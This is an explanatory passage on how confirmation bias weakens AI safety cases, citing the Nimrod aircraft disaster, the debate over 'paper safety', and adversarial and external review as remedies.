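Developers usually write their own safety cases, and they usually want to release the system. Critics say this invites *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret evidence as supporting it. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a developer that wants to show its model can't carry out cyberattacks and so chooses tests on which the model is less likely to reveal that ability. A completeness claim is especially vulnerable to this bias because a team that expects to find no more hazards can stop looking.

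In 2006 a British air force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had failed to deal with the design flaws behind the fire. A public review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case largely as paperwork.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad effects on how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case consists largely of such evidence, which developers should gather from the start of a project until they retire the system. They call a case used merely to approve a decision "paper safety". They also criticise much of the existing work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the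 moment of release. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. Their reply successfully defends safety cases done well, but the Nimrod safety case shows that even an experienced industry can do them badly.

Barrett and colleagues propose using one bias to offset another. The developer argues that the system is safe, and challengers inside and outside the company try to show that it isn't. Developers can also imagine that their safety case has failed and ask what the most likely reason would be. This may help counter the tendency to overlook missing causes seen in the fault-tree experiments. External reviewers sometimes find risks that insiders miss. One external review of a missile-defence system found that it might launch a missile by accident, and a person involved credited this partly to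 the reviewers not wanting to confirm that the system was safe.

A trial also has a judge and rules that give both sides access to the evidence, whereas the reviewers of DeepMind's case had about four person-months between them and no access to the company's internal risk analysis. Setting biases against each other also does nothing about a hazard that neither side has imagined. Challengers are biased too, because a person whose job is to find defeaters will nearly always find some. A decision-maker who counts defeaters would reject safe systems along with dangerous ones, so it is better to ask how likely each defeater is to be correct and how much harm would follow if it were.
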